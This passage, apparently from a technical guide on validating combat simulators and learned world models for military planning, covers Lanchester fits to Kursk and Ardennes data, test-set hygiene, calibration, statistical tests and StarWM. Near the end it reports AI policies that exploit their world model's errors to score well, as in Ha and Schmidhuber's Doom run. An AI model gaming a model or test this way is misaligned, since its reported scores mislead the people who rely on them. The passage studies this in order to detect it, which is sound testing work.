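Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima gave the square law early support. Engel had daily strengths for the Americans, but only starting and final strengths for the Japanese. According to Dinges, Engel gave no measure of fit and concluded that other versions of the law could fit too. Detailed daily records of both sides became available only with databases on the Ardennes campaign (1989) and the Battle of Kursk (1996). The Kursk database required German and Russian researchers and translators, and yields 14 usable days.

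Researchers then disagreed about which law best fitted the same campaign. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, combined troops, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one weighted strength for each side, fitted 10 days of the Ardennes data and favoured the linear law. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties and favoured the logarithmic law after finding that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain that the results differ because many combinations of exponents fit about equally well, so small differences in method decide which one fits best. None of the three laws fitted either battle particularly well.

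The table shows how much the Kursk results depend on how the data are handled. It combines findings from Lucas and Turkes, from Dinges, and from Lucas and Dinges's *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), some of them as summarised in Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce's *Putting the art before the force* (2010). R² is the share of the variation in daily losses that a model accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average loss every day.

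| Kursk data used | Linear law | Logarithmic law | Square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Only the units fighting that day | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Battle split into four phases | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

In the last row, the three laws do no better than predicting the average loss in each phase, which Lucas and Dinges also tried. That prediction used no force numbers and scored 0.8 too. Knowing whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences or withdrawing was as useful as knowing the strength of both armies.

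Battle records also reflect what commanders chose to do. Pincombe and colleagues found that a side's losses at Kursk correlated more closely with its own strength than with the enemy's. One proposed explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses. Pincombe and colleagues accept that this happens but doubt that it explains the whole pattern. The practice is a serious problem for a world model trained on battle records, because the model could learn that reinforcing a sector increases its losses. A planner using that model would then leave the most dangerous sectors thinly held. Simulator logs largely avoid this problem if the logging policy varies its orders at random.

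An army loses only a small share of its strength in a day, so even a forecast of no change would look accurate if scored on total strength. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) refitted the square law as each battle went on and used it to predict the next day's strength. In two of three set-ups, its forecasts of Soviet strength at Kursk were off by only about 1.3% on average. But its R² for daily losses was negative, meaning it did worse than predicting the battle's average loss every day. A tester should therefore score a world model on the changes it predicts as well as on the totals.

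Liang and colleagues' own model did better at Kursk. In its simplest form, it predicts that each side will lose the same fraction of its strength as it lost the day before. That calculation does not include the enemy, so a planner could not use it to compare two ways of fighting, however accurate its forecasts.

### Newer records from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more data, but with large gaps. *Analyzing Russia–Ukraine War Patterns Based on Lanchester Model Using SINDy Algorithm* (Chung and Jeong, 2024) fits Lanchester-type equations to 579 days of equipment losses. The data came from Oryx, an open-source project that counts only losses confirmed by photographs or video, so the true losses may be much higher. Both sides' starting strengths are secret. To add up different types of equipment, Chung and Jeong counted a tank as 40 and a truck as 3, weights similar to those in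 an earlier study of the Battle of Kursk.

One set of equations could not describe the whole period well. Chung and Jeong divided it into six parts with separate equations, which cut the average error from about 7% to under 2% for Russia and from about 8% to under 2% for Ukraine. In the first part, Russia was losing about four times as much weighted equipment as Ukraine, and by the fifth it was losing about 2.4 times as much. They found the dividing points from the whole record, so the result describes past fighting and does not test a forecast.

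A model of the war in Ukraine has to represent replacements as well as starting strengths, and photographs of losses don't show replacements. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* cites an Oryx count of 4,030 Russian tanks lost by June 2025, but Russia had at most 3,330 operational tanks when the invasion began.

As with the exercise runs, developers can still use the records to check parts of a simulation. CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* estimates that Russian forces advanced 15 to 70 metres a day in their most prominent offensives after early 2024. If a simulator's attackers regularly gain several kilometres a day under similar conditions, its developers should be able to explain why.

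### The "base of sand"

Few organisations have checked an actual combat simulation against such records. Lawrence (2019), who managed the Ardennes and Kursk database projects, writes in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* that both databases were meant for this purpose. Some of their categories matched those of a campaign model that the US Army never finished. The Army did check an older model against the Ardennes data, and Lawrence calls this one of the few real validations done outside The Dupuy Institute. When Lawrence wrote, nobody had used the Kursk data to validate a simulation. Lawrence heads the institute, which sells this kind of work, and so has an interest in saying that validation is rare, but others had made the same complaint long before.

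Davis and Blumenthal, who had both built military models, argued in 1991 that the US Defense Department was coming to depend on models that stood on "a base of sand". The department spent little on collecting evidence about combat. Analysts often took parameters from more detailed models that their organisations had already accepted, and the results included attrition rates far higher than any in history. When NATO wanted to know in 1989 how far it could safely cut its forces, analysts' estimates of the minimum ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and at first the analysts did not mention the uncertainty.

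The paper also criticises how military organisations decided to accept a model. One common test was whether a new model gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. The convoy's developers promise the same of their world model. This is reasonable for a copy of the simulator, provided that nobody treats agreement with the simulator as evidence about combat.

Others had already made this criticism. US government auditors at the GAO wrote in 1980 that the scientific understanding of conventional war was in a "relatively primitive state". The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes a RAND analyst who in 1975 wanted a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work.

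### Expert judgement

Experts are quick to consult and can catch gross errors in situations that no database covers. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* mentions a US Army air-defence unit that realised its planning wargames were producing unrealistic estimates of casualties and destroyed equipment.

Experts who judge a simulator may have learned what to expect from earlier simulations. Davis and Blumenthal describe officers who "learned" from large exercises that certain regions were impassable, because the game averaged the terrain over large hexagons. Others came to believe that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models underestimated the effect of surprise and rapid manoeuvre. An officer trained this way would probably find a simulator with the same faults realistic. Experts can also assume that the enemy shares their own side's habits.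 The same exercises typically limited Soviet attack speeds to what Western officers found plausible, although Soviet doctrine called for faster attacks.

As a precaution, testers can ask an officer who knows the ground to write down the expected transit time and the likely ambush points before seeing the simulator's output, and then compare the two. The officer's answers can show where to check the simulator more closely, but they will not establish an arrival probability to within 0.10.

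### A simulator as the referent

In a simulator, testers can replay the same situation with different orders, which no exercise or archive allows. The simulator also records every position and loss exactly, and the convoy testers can run thousands of comparisons.

*Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026) uses a simulator this way for combat. The study fitted a Lanchester model to a detailed simulation of a meeting engagement, in which two moving forces run into each other, and compared the losses in the model with those in the simulation. The comparison could show which statistical method best reproduced the simulated losses, but not whether a real engagement would produce similar ones. More detail does not settle that question, since a detailed model may also leave things out. A National Academies report says that high-resolution models used to calibrate simpler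 ones were too narrow in scope and had incomplete information even within that scope.

Wind tunnels supply measurements that combat lacks, so researchers in aerodynamics can test both a simulation and the model trained to replace it against real data. For *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) trained a neural network to replace a fluid simulation of air flowing over a wing section. The network predicted lift and drag from the angle of the wing and the Reynolds number, which describes the flow conditions. The researchers ran the simulation at three Reynolds numbers and at angles from −10° to 10°, then compared both the simulation and the network with published wind-tunnel data.

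The network copied the simulation almost perfectly. In repeated tests on simulation results held out of training, its typical error in the lift coefficient, which reaches about 1 in this range, was about 0.0006. Against the wind tunnel, its relative error was below 20% over most of the range, and larger near 0°, where there is hardly any lift. These errors closely followed the simulation's, so Kirsch and colleagues concluded that most of them came from the simulation. At some angles the network came closer to the wind tunnel than the simulation did, because its small departures from the simulation happened to be toward the wind tunnel measurements. Comparing the network only with the simulation would have shown the 0.0006 error but not the errors against the wind tunnel.

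The errors along this chain add with their signs, as the convoy's two gaps do. The uncertainty about the total combines differently. Kirsch and colleagues extended an engineering standard to include the network:

U = √(U_num² + U_input² + U_D² + U_surr²).

U_num is the numerical uncertainty from dividing the air into a finite grid, U_input comes from imperfectly known inputs, U_D from the measurements, and U_surr from differences between repeated trainings of the network. The paper does not estimate U_input, which it says could be significant, so its estimate of the total uncertainty is probably too low.

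For the convoy, the uncertainty is about ±0.05 from 385 replays of a plan and roughly ±0.25 from the 12 live runs. The combined uncertainty is √(0.05² + 0.25²), or about ±0.25. Four times as many replays would halve the simulator's uncertainty but hardly change the total.

The square-root formula also assumes that the sources of uncertainty are independent, and it does not account for bias, which passes along the chain at full size. In the airflow study, the errors were clearly larger than the uncertainty, so Kirsch and colleagues could suggest correcting the predictions for a known bias. The convoy testers cannot do this for arrival rates, because their 12 runs would be consistent even with a simulator that overstated the chance of arrival by 0.15.

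### Keeping the test data honest

Whatever the referent, the comparison is valid only if it uses data that did not help to build the model. If a developer set aside a random 10% of the convoy log's 800,000 records for testing, about 99% of the test records from the middle of a game would have at least one neighbouring step in the training data. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, and the record after a test record even contains the correct answer, since it starts from the state that the model has to predict. The testers should therefore set aside whole games rather than random records.

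Whole games held out for testing can still be too similar to the training games. Suppose the 20,000 games came from 50 starting set-ups, each played 400 times with different random draws. If the testers pick games at random, every set-up will almost certainly appear in both training and test data. Setting aside every game from five set-ups, or better, from a whole family of related set-ups, shows whether the model has learned more than the particular games it trained on. (Situations unlike anything in the log need separate tests.) Kirsch and colleagues made a similar check by predicting lift and drag at a Reynolds number they had not simulated, and the network did about as well there. That number lay between two they had simulated, and they left predictions outside the range to future work.

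Someone outside the development team should keep the test set and record each use of it. Otherwise developers can try many versions and keep the one that happens to suit the test games. Suppose 20 versions each predict the winner correctly 75% of the time, and developers score them on 400 games. If the scores vary independently, the best version will appear about four percentage points more accurate than it is. Developers need a separate set of games for choosing between versions. The 12 live runs need the same protection, because once the simulator's developers have tuned it to match those runs, a match no longer helps show that the simulator is accurate.

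The choice of which run to count as the test also matters. In a 1997 account, The Dupuy Institute describes trying its combat model on battles from the First World War onwards, taking care to avoid "tweaking". It first ran each battle with both sides equally effective, used the result to work out what their relative effectiveness should have been, and ran the battle again with that value. Only the first run tests a prediction, because the second uses information from the battle's outcome.

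Finally, the testers should check the model on actions that the logged players seldom took. Only 800 records in the convoy log, or 0.1%, involve the riverbed, and they could come from as few as 20 games. A test set made from a random tenth of the games might include only two of those. The testers can run 200 new simulator games in which the convoy has to use the riverbed, which takes 33 hours on one machine. They should report those results separately, because an average over all the test games would hide them. Records of real battles can't be extended in this way, since nobody can find out how Kursk would have gone if a commander had chosen differently.

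### Do wargames predict anything?

Many wargamers would object to this kind of comparison because they see wargames as a way to explore decisions, not to forecast battles. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a study of AI agents for combat simulations, argues that wargames cannot predict or fully replicate real events but give insight into how people might decide in war. It also cites the wargame designers Perla and McGrady, who want games used alongside exercises, analysis and history. Davis and Blumenthal similarly saw combat models "less as answer machines" than as tools for exploration, and thought the word "validation" suggested too much certainty.

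The objection is correct for a game in which officers argue over a plan and discover something they had overlooked. They can learn from the game even if its losses are unrealistic, as long as the lesson doesn't come from those losses.

AI is making that kind of game harder to separate from a simulation study. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), the wargamer James Moorhouse notes that cost usually limited human games to one or two runs, while AI can now play a scenario thousands of times, which blurs the line between a wargame and an experiment. Moorhouse wants methods updated to reflect this, including a way to validate judgements made with AI help. Wargaming Weekly reports that William Marcellino fears the distinction between wargaming and modelling is being lost.

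A planner that ranks plans by their predicted outcomes relies on forecasts, even if everyone calls it a wargaming tool. The convoy staff act on a forecast when they apply their 0.10 rule, so someone has to show that the forecast is good enough.

The staff could avoid most of this burden by changing the intended use. If the planner only suggested routes for officers to attack in a human wargame, a bad suggestion would mainly waste their time. The testers would then need to show that its suggestions were varied and physically possible. They would also have to drop the 0.10 rule.

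## Testing the model's predictions

Once the convoy testers have held-out games and a simulator to compare against, they can check the world model's predictions. Single-step predictions are the easiest to check, and their errors are the easiest to diagnose. A model that predicts single steps well can still fail over a whole game, on the few events that decide the game, or when the planner gives an order that the logged players never gave.

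### Single steps

For a one-step test, testers give the model a recorded state and the order that followed, then compare its prediction with the next state in the log. They can average the position error in metres and count correct predictions for categories such as "moving" or "destroyed". If the model gives probabilities, they can average the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Confident mistakes raise this score sharply, since an outcome given a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 and one given 0.01 scores 4.6.

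Testers should compare each of the model's errors with the error from a forecast of no change, as with the daily losses at Kursk. An error of 30 metres is good for a truck that usually moves 300 metres in a step, but poor for a dug-in patrol. Testers should report each kind of unit separately, because stationary units lower the average error and make the model look more accurate than it is for moving ones.

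A world model's one-step prediction error is a weak guide to how useful the model will be for planning. *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey, treats accurate prediction and useful decisions as separate properties, and cites earlier work showing that a model's one-step likelihood does not always correlate with good control. One reason is that a one-step test starts every prediction from a true state, whereas a planner training in imagination starts from a true state only once, and each later prediction starts from the model's previous one.

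### Longer rollouts and compounding error

In a rollout test, the model receives the starting state and the recorded orders, then uses each state it predicts as the input for predicting the next. Testers measure the error after several numbers of steps, such as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40. The error usually grows with the number of steps, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a short derivation of how fast it can grow in a game without chance events.

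Let eₖ be the distance between the predicted and true states after k steps. Suppose the model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and the game itself multiplies any existing gap between two states by at most L. Then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L × eₖ + ε.

Both games start in the same state, so e₀ = 0, and repeating the step gives

eₖ ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a similar bound. The error levels off if L is below 1, grows in proportion to the number of steps if L is 1, and can grow geometrically if L is above 1. With a one-step error of 10 metres, the error after 40 steps is at most 99 metres for L = 0.9, 400 metres for L = 1 and 4.4 kilometres for L = 1.1. Errors in a convoy's position tend to shrink when it regroups at fixed checkpoints and grow when it is on the edge of the patrol's view, where a few metres can decide whether the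 patrol attacks. The simulation lemma gives the corresponding bound for probabilities.

Errors also compound because the developers trained the model on true states, so it never learned to predict from slightly wrong ones. The formula leaves this out because it assumes the same ε everywhere. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, show the problem in a model that generates video of a robot arm. Within seconds of running on its own output, the model turned a bowl into a shapeless blob. They then trained it on its own rollouts. The model generated up to nine clips in a row and then 16 alternative continuations, and the training favoured those closest to the real video. The retrained model beat the original in about 98% of paired comparisons. The scores measured how the video looked, so they do not show whether a planner would choose better. *A Definition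 and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies for compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it.

Even a perfect model will soon depart from the recorded game, because chance events will turn out differently in its rollout. To measure how much departure is normal, testers can run the simulator in pairs, with both runs starting from the same state and using the same orders. If a convoy's positions in the two runs are 600 metres apart on average at a given step, a world model with an average error of 600 metres at that step may be as good as the simulator. But a model that always predicts the average path will have a lower error than a perfect one, because the average path stays closer to the range of possible outcomes than a single random path does. A low rollout error can therefore mean that the model has averaged out the chance events.

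### Hits, detections and losses

A few events decide most games, but they have little effect on accuracy averaged over all steps. Suppose a naval game has 10,000 test steps and a ship is hit in 100 of them. A model that never predicts a hit is right on 99% of steps. Another model that predicts 80 of the 100 hits but also raises 130 false alarms is right on only 98.5%, though it is the only one that could warn a planner of a hit.

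Testers should therefore count events separately. *Recall* is the share of real hits that the model predicted, and *precision* is the share of predicted hits that were real. Researchers often combine the two into an *F1 score*, their harmonic mean. The second model has a recall of 80% and a precision of 38%, which give an F1 score of 0.52. The model that never predicts a hit scores 0. Developers can also change the training so that rare but important outcomes count for more. *IFPV* (2026), one of the few published world models for military planning, gives high-value units extra weight.

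Counts of correct and incorrect predictions suit events that the game state largely determines. They underrate a good model when outcomes depend heavily on chance. If testers count a hit as predicted only when its probability is above one half, a model that correctly gives every shot a 30% chance of hitting will never predict one. For such events, testers have to check whether the predicted probabilities match how often they happen.

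### Stated probabilities

A model is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose the convoy's world model gives the patrol a 70% chance of spotting the convoy in 200 separate games, and the patrol spots it in 116 of them, or 58%. If 70% were correct, the standard error of the observed rate would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032.

The gap of 0.12 is 3.7 standard errors. If the model were well calibrated, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 tries, so the model is miscalibrated. This calculation requires 200 independent cases. Using 200 steps from five games would not meet that requirement, because steps from the same game are not independent.

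Testers repeat this for forecasts near 10%, 20% and so on, and plot the observed rates against the stated ones in a *reliability diagram*. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two rates, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Testers should compute it at several horizons. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) did this for a model of hospital patients and found that calibration generally worsened the further ahead the model ran on its own predictions.

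Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives every crossing the overall average chance of detection is calibrated but cannot tell a safe route from a dangerous one. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) therefore adds the *C index*. This compares cases in which the event happened with cases in which it did not, and measures how often the model gave the higher probability to the case in which it happened. Guessing scores 0.5. The guidebook also uses the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and treats anything above 0.25 as no better than a coin flip. That threshold is far too lenient for rare events. If ships are hit in 1% of steps, a model that always gives a probability of zero has a Brier score of 0.01.

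Many models also give a standard deviation for quantities such as position. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested four models of a robot's movement and found that their typical errors were roughly 10 to 10,000 times their stated standard deviations. The robot system discards these standard deviations, but a planner that used them to avoid uncertain routes would rate almost every route as certain. The test used only four independent runs, and one apparent result at short horizons was an artefact of that small sample.

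### The spread of outcomes

A model can predict the average outcome correctly and still predict an outcome that never happens. Suppose a patrol is equally likely to miss a convoy, which then loses nothing, or to find it and destroy eight trucks. A model that always predicts a loss of four trucks has the right mean. A commander who can tolerate losing five trucks would approve the plan based on that prediction, although the convoy would lose eight trucks half the time.

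To check the spread, the testers start the simulator and the world model many times from the same state, under the same policy, and compare the two sets of outcomes. For a continuous quantity, such as the closest the patrol comes to the convoy, they can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = the largest value, over all distances x, of |F_model(x) − F_sim(x)|,

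where F(x) is the share of games with a closest approach of at most x. If the patrol comes within 500 metres in 45% of simulator games and 60% of world-model games, D is at least 0.15. With 200 simulator games, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level once D exceeds about 0.10. Extra world-model games barely lower that threshold, because the scarce simulator games limit the test.

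Pooling games from different starting states can hide an error. A model that rates dangerous crossings as safe and safe ones as dangerous may still produce the right overall mix of outcomes. Some testers check only that a live result falls within the range of simulated ones. The guidebook advises against this, partly because the check doesn't show where the predictions are poor. A model whose simulated results are spread far too widely would also pass.

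### Changing the order from the same state

A planner depends on "what if" predictions, and recorded games are a poor test of them because each record holds one order and one result. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain how a model can fit the records without learning what actions do. Suppose every logged convoy speeds up at a certain bend. The model can predict the next position from the bend alone, and ignoring the speed order costs it nothing. It should learn P(s′ | s, a), but the average over the logged policy's choices,

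P_π(s′ | s) = the sum over actions a of π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a),

fits the log about equally well wherever that policy nearly always does the same thing. When the planner proposes to take the bend slowly, the model still predicts a fast convoy.

Nam and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions depend on the action. They held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and averaged how much the prediction changed. In four simulated environments, mostly robot tasks, the predictions responded less to the action where the goal had dictated the recorded behaviour. A model trained on pushing a block to a target failed at steering around the block, although both tasks use the same simple movements.

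They also tested models on new combinations of familiar states and actions, giving some of them the exact state instead of images. The rollout errors of these models often rose by a factor of roughly 10 to 1,000 in tasks that involved contact with objects, but rose far less, and sometimes fell, in tasks that involved only free movement. Combat is probably more like the contact tasks, since the effect of an order depends on where both sides are.

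A model that responds to a changed order may still respond wrongly. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) found that a model weakened the effects of changed actions in a simple two-dimensional simulation, and notes that a response of any size can go in the wrong direction. Testers therefore need to know what really follows each action, which is difficult to establish for robot video. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested models on 800 recorded episodes and, separately, on 160 conditions with changed actions. For the changed actions, three people had to judge 960 videos for visible defects.

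If the simulator can save and restore a game, wargame testers can use it to see what different orders would lead to from the same point. The convoy testers could restore a game at step 15, try four different orders, and run the next five steps 100 times for each. At 15 seconds a step, this takes about eight hours. They would then compare each order's effect in the simulator with its effect in the world model. For example, they could compare how much further from the patrol the convoy ends up if it halts. Comparing effects instead of raw positions stops a model from scoring well just because most of the scene stays the same.

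*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a world model could choose between plans for teams of agents, in tasks that include small StarCraft battles. At each step, a fixed policy proposed eight plans from the current state, and the world model ranked them by predicted score. The predicted scores correlated positively with the scores achieved, and choosing the top-ranked plan gave a higher average score than choosing at random in 23 of 30 settings. However, the policy was trained on the same recorded games as the world model, so the test did not include plans far outside those games.

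Even a perfect model of the records cannot answer one kind of "what if" question. Suppose the patrol found the convoy in one exercise run, and an officer asks whether taking the other road would have saved it that day. The answer depends on hidden circumstances, such as how alert the patrol was. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that worlds with different answers to such questions can produce the same records. Choosing between future plans requires only the average outcome over those circumstances, so this limit matters mainly for reviews after a game. In a simulator, analysts can replay the game with the same random seed and send the convoy down the other road, though that change may affect which random number decides which event.

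### Statistical tests in defence validation

Defence testers often have to compare a simulation with a handful of live trials. The guidebook describes several tests for this and draws on Wojton, Avery and colleagues (2019), in *Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis*. Besides the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the main ones are:

- The *t-test* compares two averages, such as simulated and live transit times.
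- *Fisher's exact test* compares two success rates and suits small samples.
- *Analysis of variance* combines trials from many conditions and estimates whether results differ between the simulation and the live trials, and whether that difference depends on the conditions.
- *Fisher's combined test* merges the results of several separate tests into one.

All of these tests assume that the model and the referent agree, and reject that assumption only if it would make the data surprising. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the assumption is true. Testers usually reject agreement when the p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value may mean that the model is good or that there were too few trials to show that it is bad.

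The guidebook's example shows how easily the second can happen. A model succeeds in 8 of 22 runs and the real system in 1 of 4 trials. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1, so there is no evidence of disagreement. But if the real system had succeeded in 3 of the 4 trials, twice the model's rate, the p-value would still have been about 0.28. Only four successes in the four live trials would have counted against this model, so a developer who wants to pass such a test has a reason to run fewer trials.

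An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the difference between the model and the simulator is at least as large as a stated tolerance. The model passes only if the data rule that out, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the tolerance. Suppose the convoy's world model predicts the patrol's chance of spotting the convoy, the tolerance is 0.05, and the true chance is about 0.3. With 100 simulator games, the interval extends about 0.075 either way, so even a model that predicts this chance perfectly fails. Giving such a model an 80% chance of passing takes about 720 games, or five days on one machine. An ordinary test, which starts from the assumption that there is no difference, is much easier to pass. With 100 games, it would miss an error of 0.08 more than half the time.

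With very large samples, by contrast, an ordinary test can reject a model for an error too small to matter. If the testers had decided that an error of 0.05 in the detection rate was acceptable, an ordinary test on 20,000 simulator games would probably still reject a model that is off by 0.01, while an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 would pass it.

Testers must also choose which conditions to try. Live trials are expensive, so they usually concentrate on a few settings that reveal broad trends. Miller (2023), in *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation*, recommends spreading simulation runs across the whole range of conditions, since a simulation may behave oddly in a small region that a live-test design would skip. A common method is the *Latin hypercube*. For 200 runs, it divides the range of each factor, such as visibility or the patrol's starting distance, into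 200 slices and uses each slice once. That rule alone would allow all the runs to lie on a diagonal line, so testers choose a version that also keeps the runs far apart.

Miller then fits a simple statistical model to the results, which shows where the simulation's output changes sharply or looks implausible. This model can also help testers choose where to run the few live trials, though Miller stresses that it cannot replace them. For the convoy, testers could run the same 200 set-ups through both the simulator and the world model and map where the two disagree. They should report that map rather than the average disagreement. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists averaging validation results across conditions as a common pitfall in its guidance, *M&S for Test and Evaluation*. If a world model overstates detection by 0.2 on the northern road and understates it by 0.2 on the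 southern one, its average error is zero, but a planner using it would send every convoy south.

The tests may work less well than their users hope. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Evaluation Framework for Assessing Validation Methods on Modeling and Simulation Models* describes a way to measure how well validation methods perform. The convoy testers could do something similar on a small scale by planting a known error in a copy of the world model, such as a patrol that never looks north, and checking whether their tests detect it.

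### StarWM: a tested world model of a war-like game

The most detailed public example comes from StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, each seeing only the area near their own forces. In February 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues published StarWM in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*. They wrote each game state out as text and trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict what the player would see five seconds later, given the orders issued in between.

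The data came from 100 games between a scripted player and the game's built-in opponent, half at each of two difficulty levels. All the games used the same map and pairing of armies, but both sides varied their strategies. Before cutting the games into overlapping five-second samples, Zhang and colleagues assigned 80 to training, 10 to choosing between versions of the model and 10 to testing. This gave 50,407 training samples and 6,579 test samples. Because the test samples overlap and come from only ten games, they provide much less evidence than 6,579 independent samples would.

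The table compares StarWM with a baseline that copies the current state. The position score is roughly the average distance between predicted and actual units, with a large penalty for each missing or invented one.

| Prediction five seconds ahead | StarWM | Copying the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals held (relative error) | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Gas held (relative error) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Tasks under way (F1, higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
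| Progress of those tasks (error in percentage points) | 0.43 | 24.81 |
| Health of own units (error in percentage points) | 4.15 | 4.81 |
| Health of enemy units (error in percentage points) | 7.90 | 9.15 |
| Positions of own forces (lower is better) | 3.46 | 8.37 |
| Positions of enemy forces (lower is better) | 18.09 | 16.13 |
| Visible enemy units (F1, higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Alerts (F1, higher is better) | 0 | 0.02 |

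Two untrained language models, one four times as large, mostly did no better than copying. StarWM did very well on the economy and the construction timetable, which follow fixed rules. It cut the error in unit health by only about 14%, and predicted enemy positions less accurately than copying did. It also failed on alerts, the rare events in the list. Some of this is unavoidable, because the player cannot see most of the enemy. Adding two earlier observations to the model's input improved the enemy position score only to 17.87.

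Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger map that the model had never seen. A version trained to predict ten seconds ahead was less accurate, and slightly worse than copying at predicting enemy health. It predicted the full ten seconds in one step, so the result does not measure how errors compound over successive predictions. The researchers also gave StarWM five different inputs from one early state, including no order, building a factory and attacking. The predictions differed in sensible ways, but the researchers did not compare them with what would have happened in the game.

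To measure the effect on play, the researchers had a language model propose an action, then let it revise the action after seeing StarWM's prediction. Across three difficulty levels, Qwen3-32B won 13 of 60 games without this help and 28 of 60 with it. The smaller Qwen3-8B played 100 games each way at the hardest of these levels, winning 5 without help and 23 with it. The 95% confidence intervals are 2–11% and 16–32%, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

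It is less clear how much of the gain came from accurate predictions. In a separate comparison of 20 games per version, the smaller player won none on its own, one when it could reconsider its action, two with predictions from an untrained model and four with StarWM. The difference between two and four wins could easily be luck. The player lacked the supplies to build units 59% of the time on its own, 9% when it could only reconsider and 6% with StarWM. The larger player's most common addition after seeing a prediction was a supply depot, so much of the benefit seems to have come from managing supplies better. Each decision by the smaller player took almost 12 seconds instead of 2, with the game paused.

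A military tester would want almost the reverse of this profile, with good predictions of the enemy and of losses even if the supply predictions were worse. The published StarWM results also don't cover calibration, the spread of outcomes or multi-step rollouts. Beyond StarWM and the small battles in Zou and colleagues' work, there is very little public testing of world models for anything like a wargame. Wang and colleagues counted only 18 evaluation benchmarks among the 200 publications they surveyed on world models in all fields, so the convoy testers would have to build most of their own tests.

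## Replaying the plans in the trusted simulator

In use, the planner picks the situations, and its search favours the ones that the world model overrates. A prediction test can miss these because the testers pick its situations. Testers therefore need to replay the planner's proposed plans in the trusted simulator and compare each plan's replayed value with its imagined value.

### Planners that learned their model's mistakes

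Ha and Schmidhuber ran the best-known experiment on this in 2018, using a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, and the player scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the player entirely inside a learned model of the scene and then put it in the real game. They repeated this with several values of the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its predictions are.

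| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random scored about 210 in the real game. At the two lowest temperatures, the trained players were almost perfect in the model but slightly worse than random in the game, because the model's monsters had almost stopped firing. In earlier runs, the player had found ways of moving that prevented fireballs from forming in the model. Raising the temperature made the model more random and such errors harder to exploit. At a temperature of 1.15, the player scored less than half as much in the model as at 0.10, but more than five times as much in the game. Of the five players, the one with the highest score in the model had the lowest score in the game.

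The same thing still happens with much larger models. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained video models of a robot arm on different kinds of data, then used reinforcement learning inside each model to improve a policy. Training inside a model learned from the robot's own undirected play raised the policy's success on the real robot by up to 65%. A model learned from human demonstrations gave smaller gains. Training there became unstable as the policy learned to exploit failures that the model predicted as successes, and the policy's success on the real robot then fell. Demonstrations mostly show tasks going well, so the model tended to predict success whatever the robot did. A wargame log has the same weakness if only competent players produced it.

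Policies don't always exploit errors in a world model, at least over short training runs. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy for 200 steps inside a world model and tested it in LIBERO, a hand-built robot simulator, where its success rate rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. The world model's own estimates were 60.1% before training and 71.9% after, both within two points of the LIBERO results. Davies and colleagues deliberately kept the training short, and a longer run would have given the policy more chances to find errors. A modest amount of search can also help. In *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent that moved around a building to identify objects succeeded in 53% of episodes when it imagined about 3 possible futures per episode, and in 61% when it imagined about 11. The convoy planner does far more search than either of these systems.

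### Why the highest-scoring plan is usually overrated

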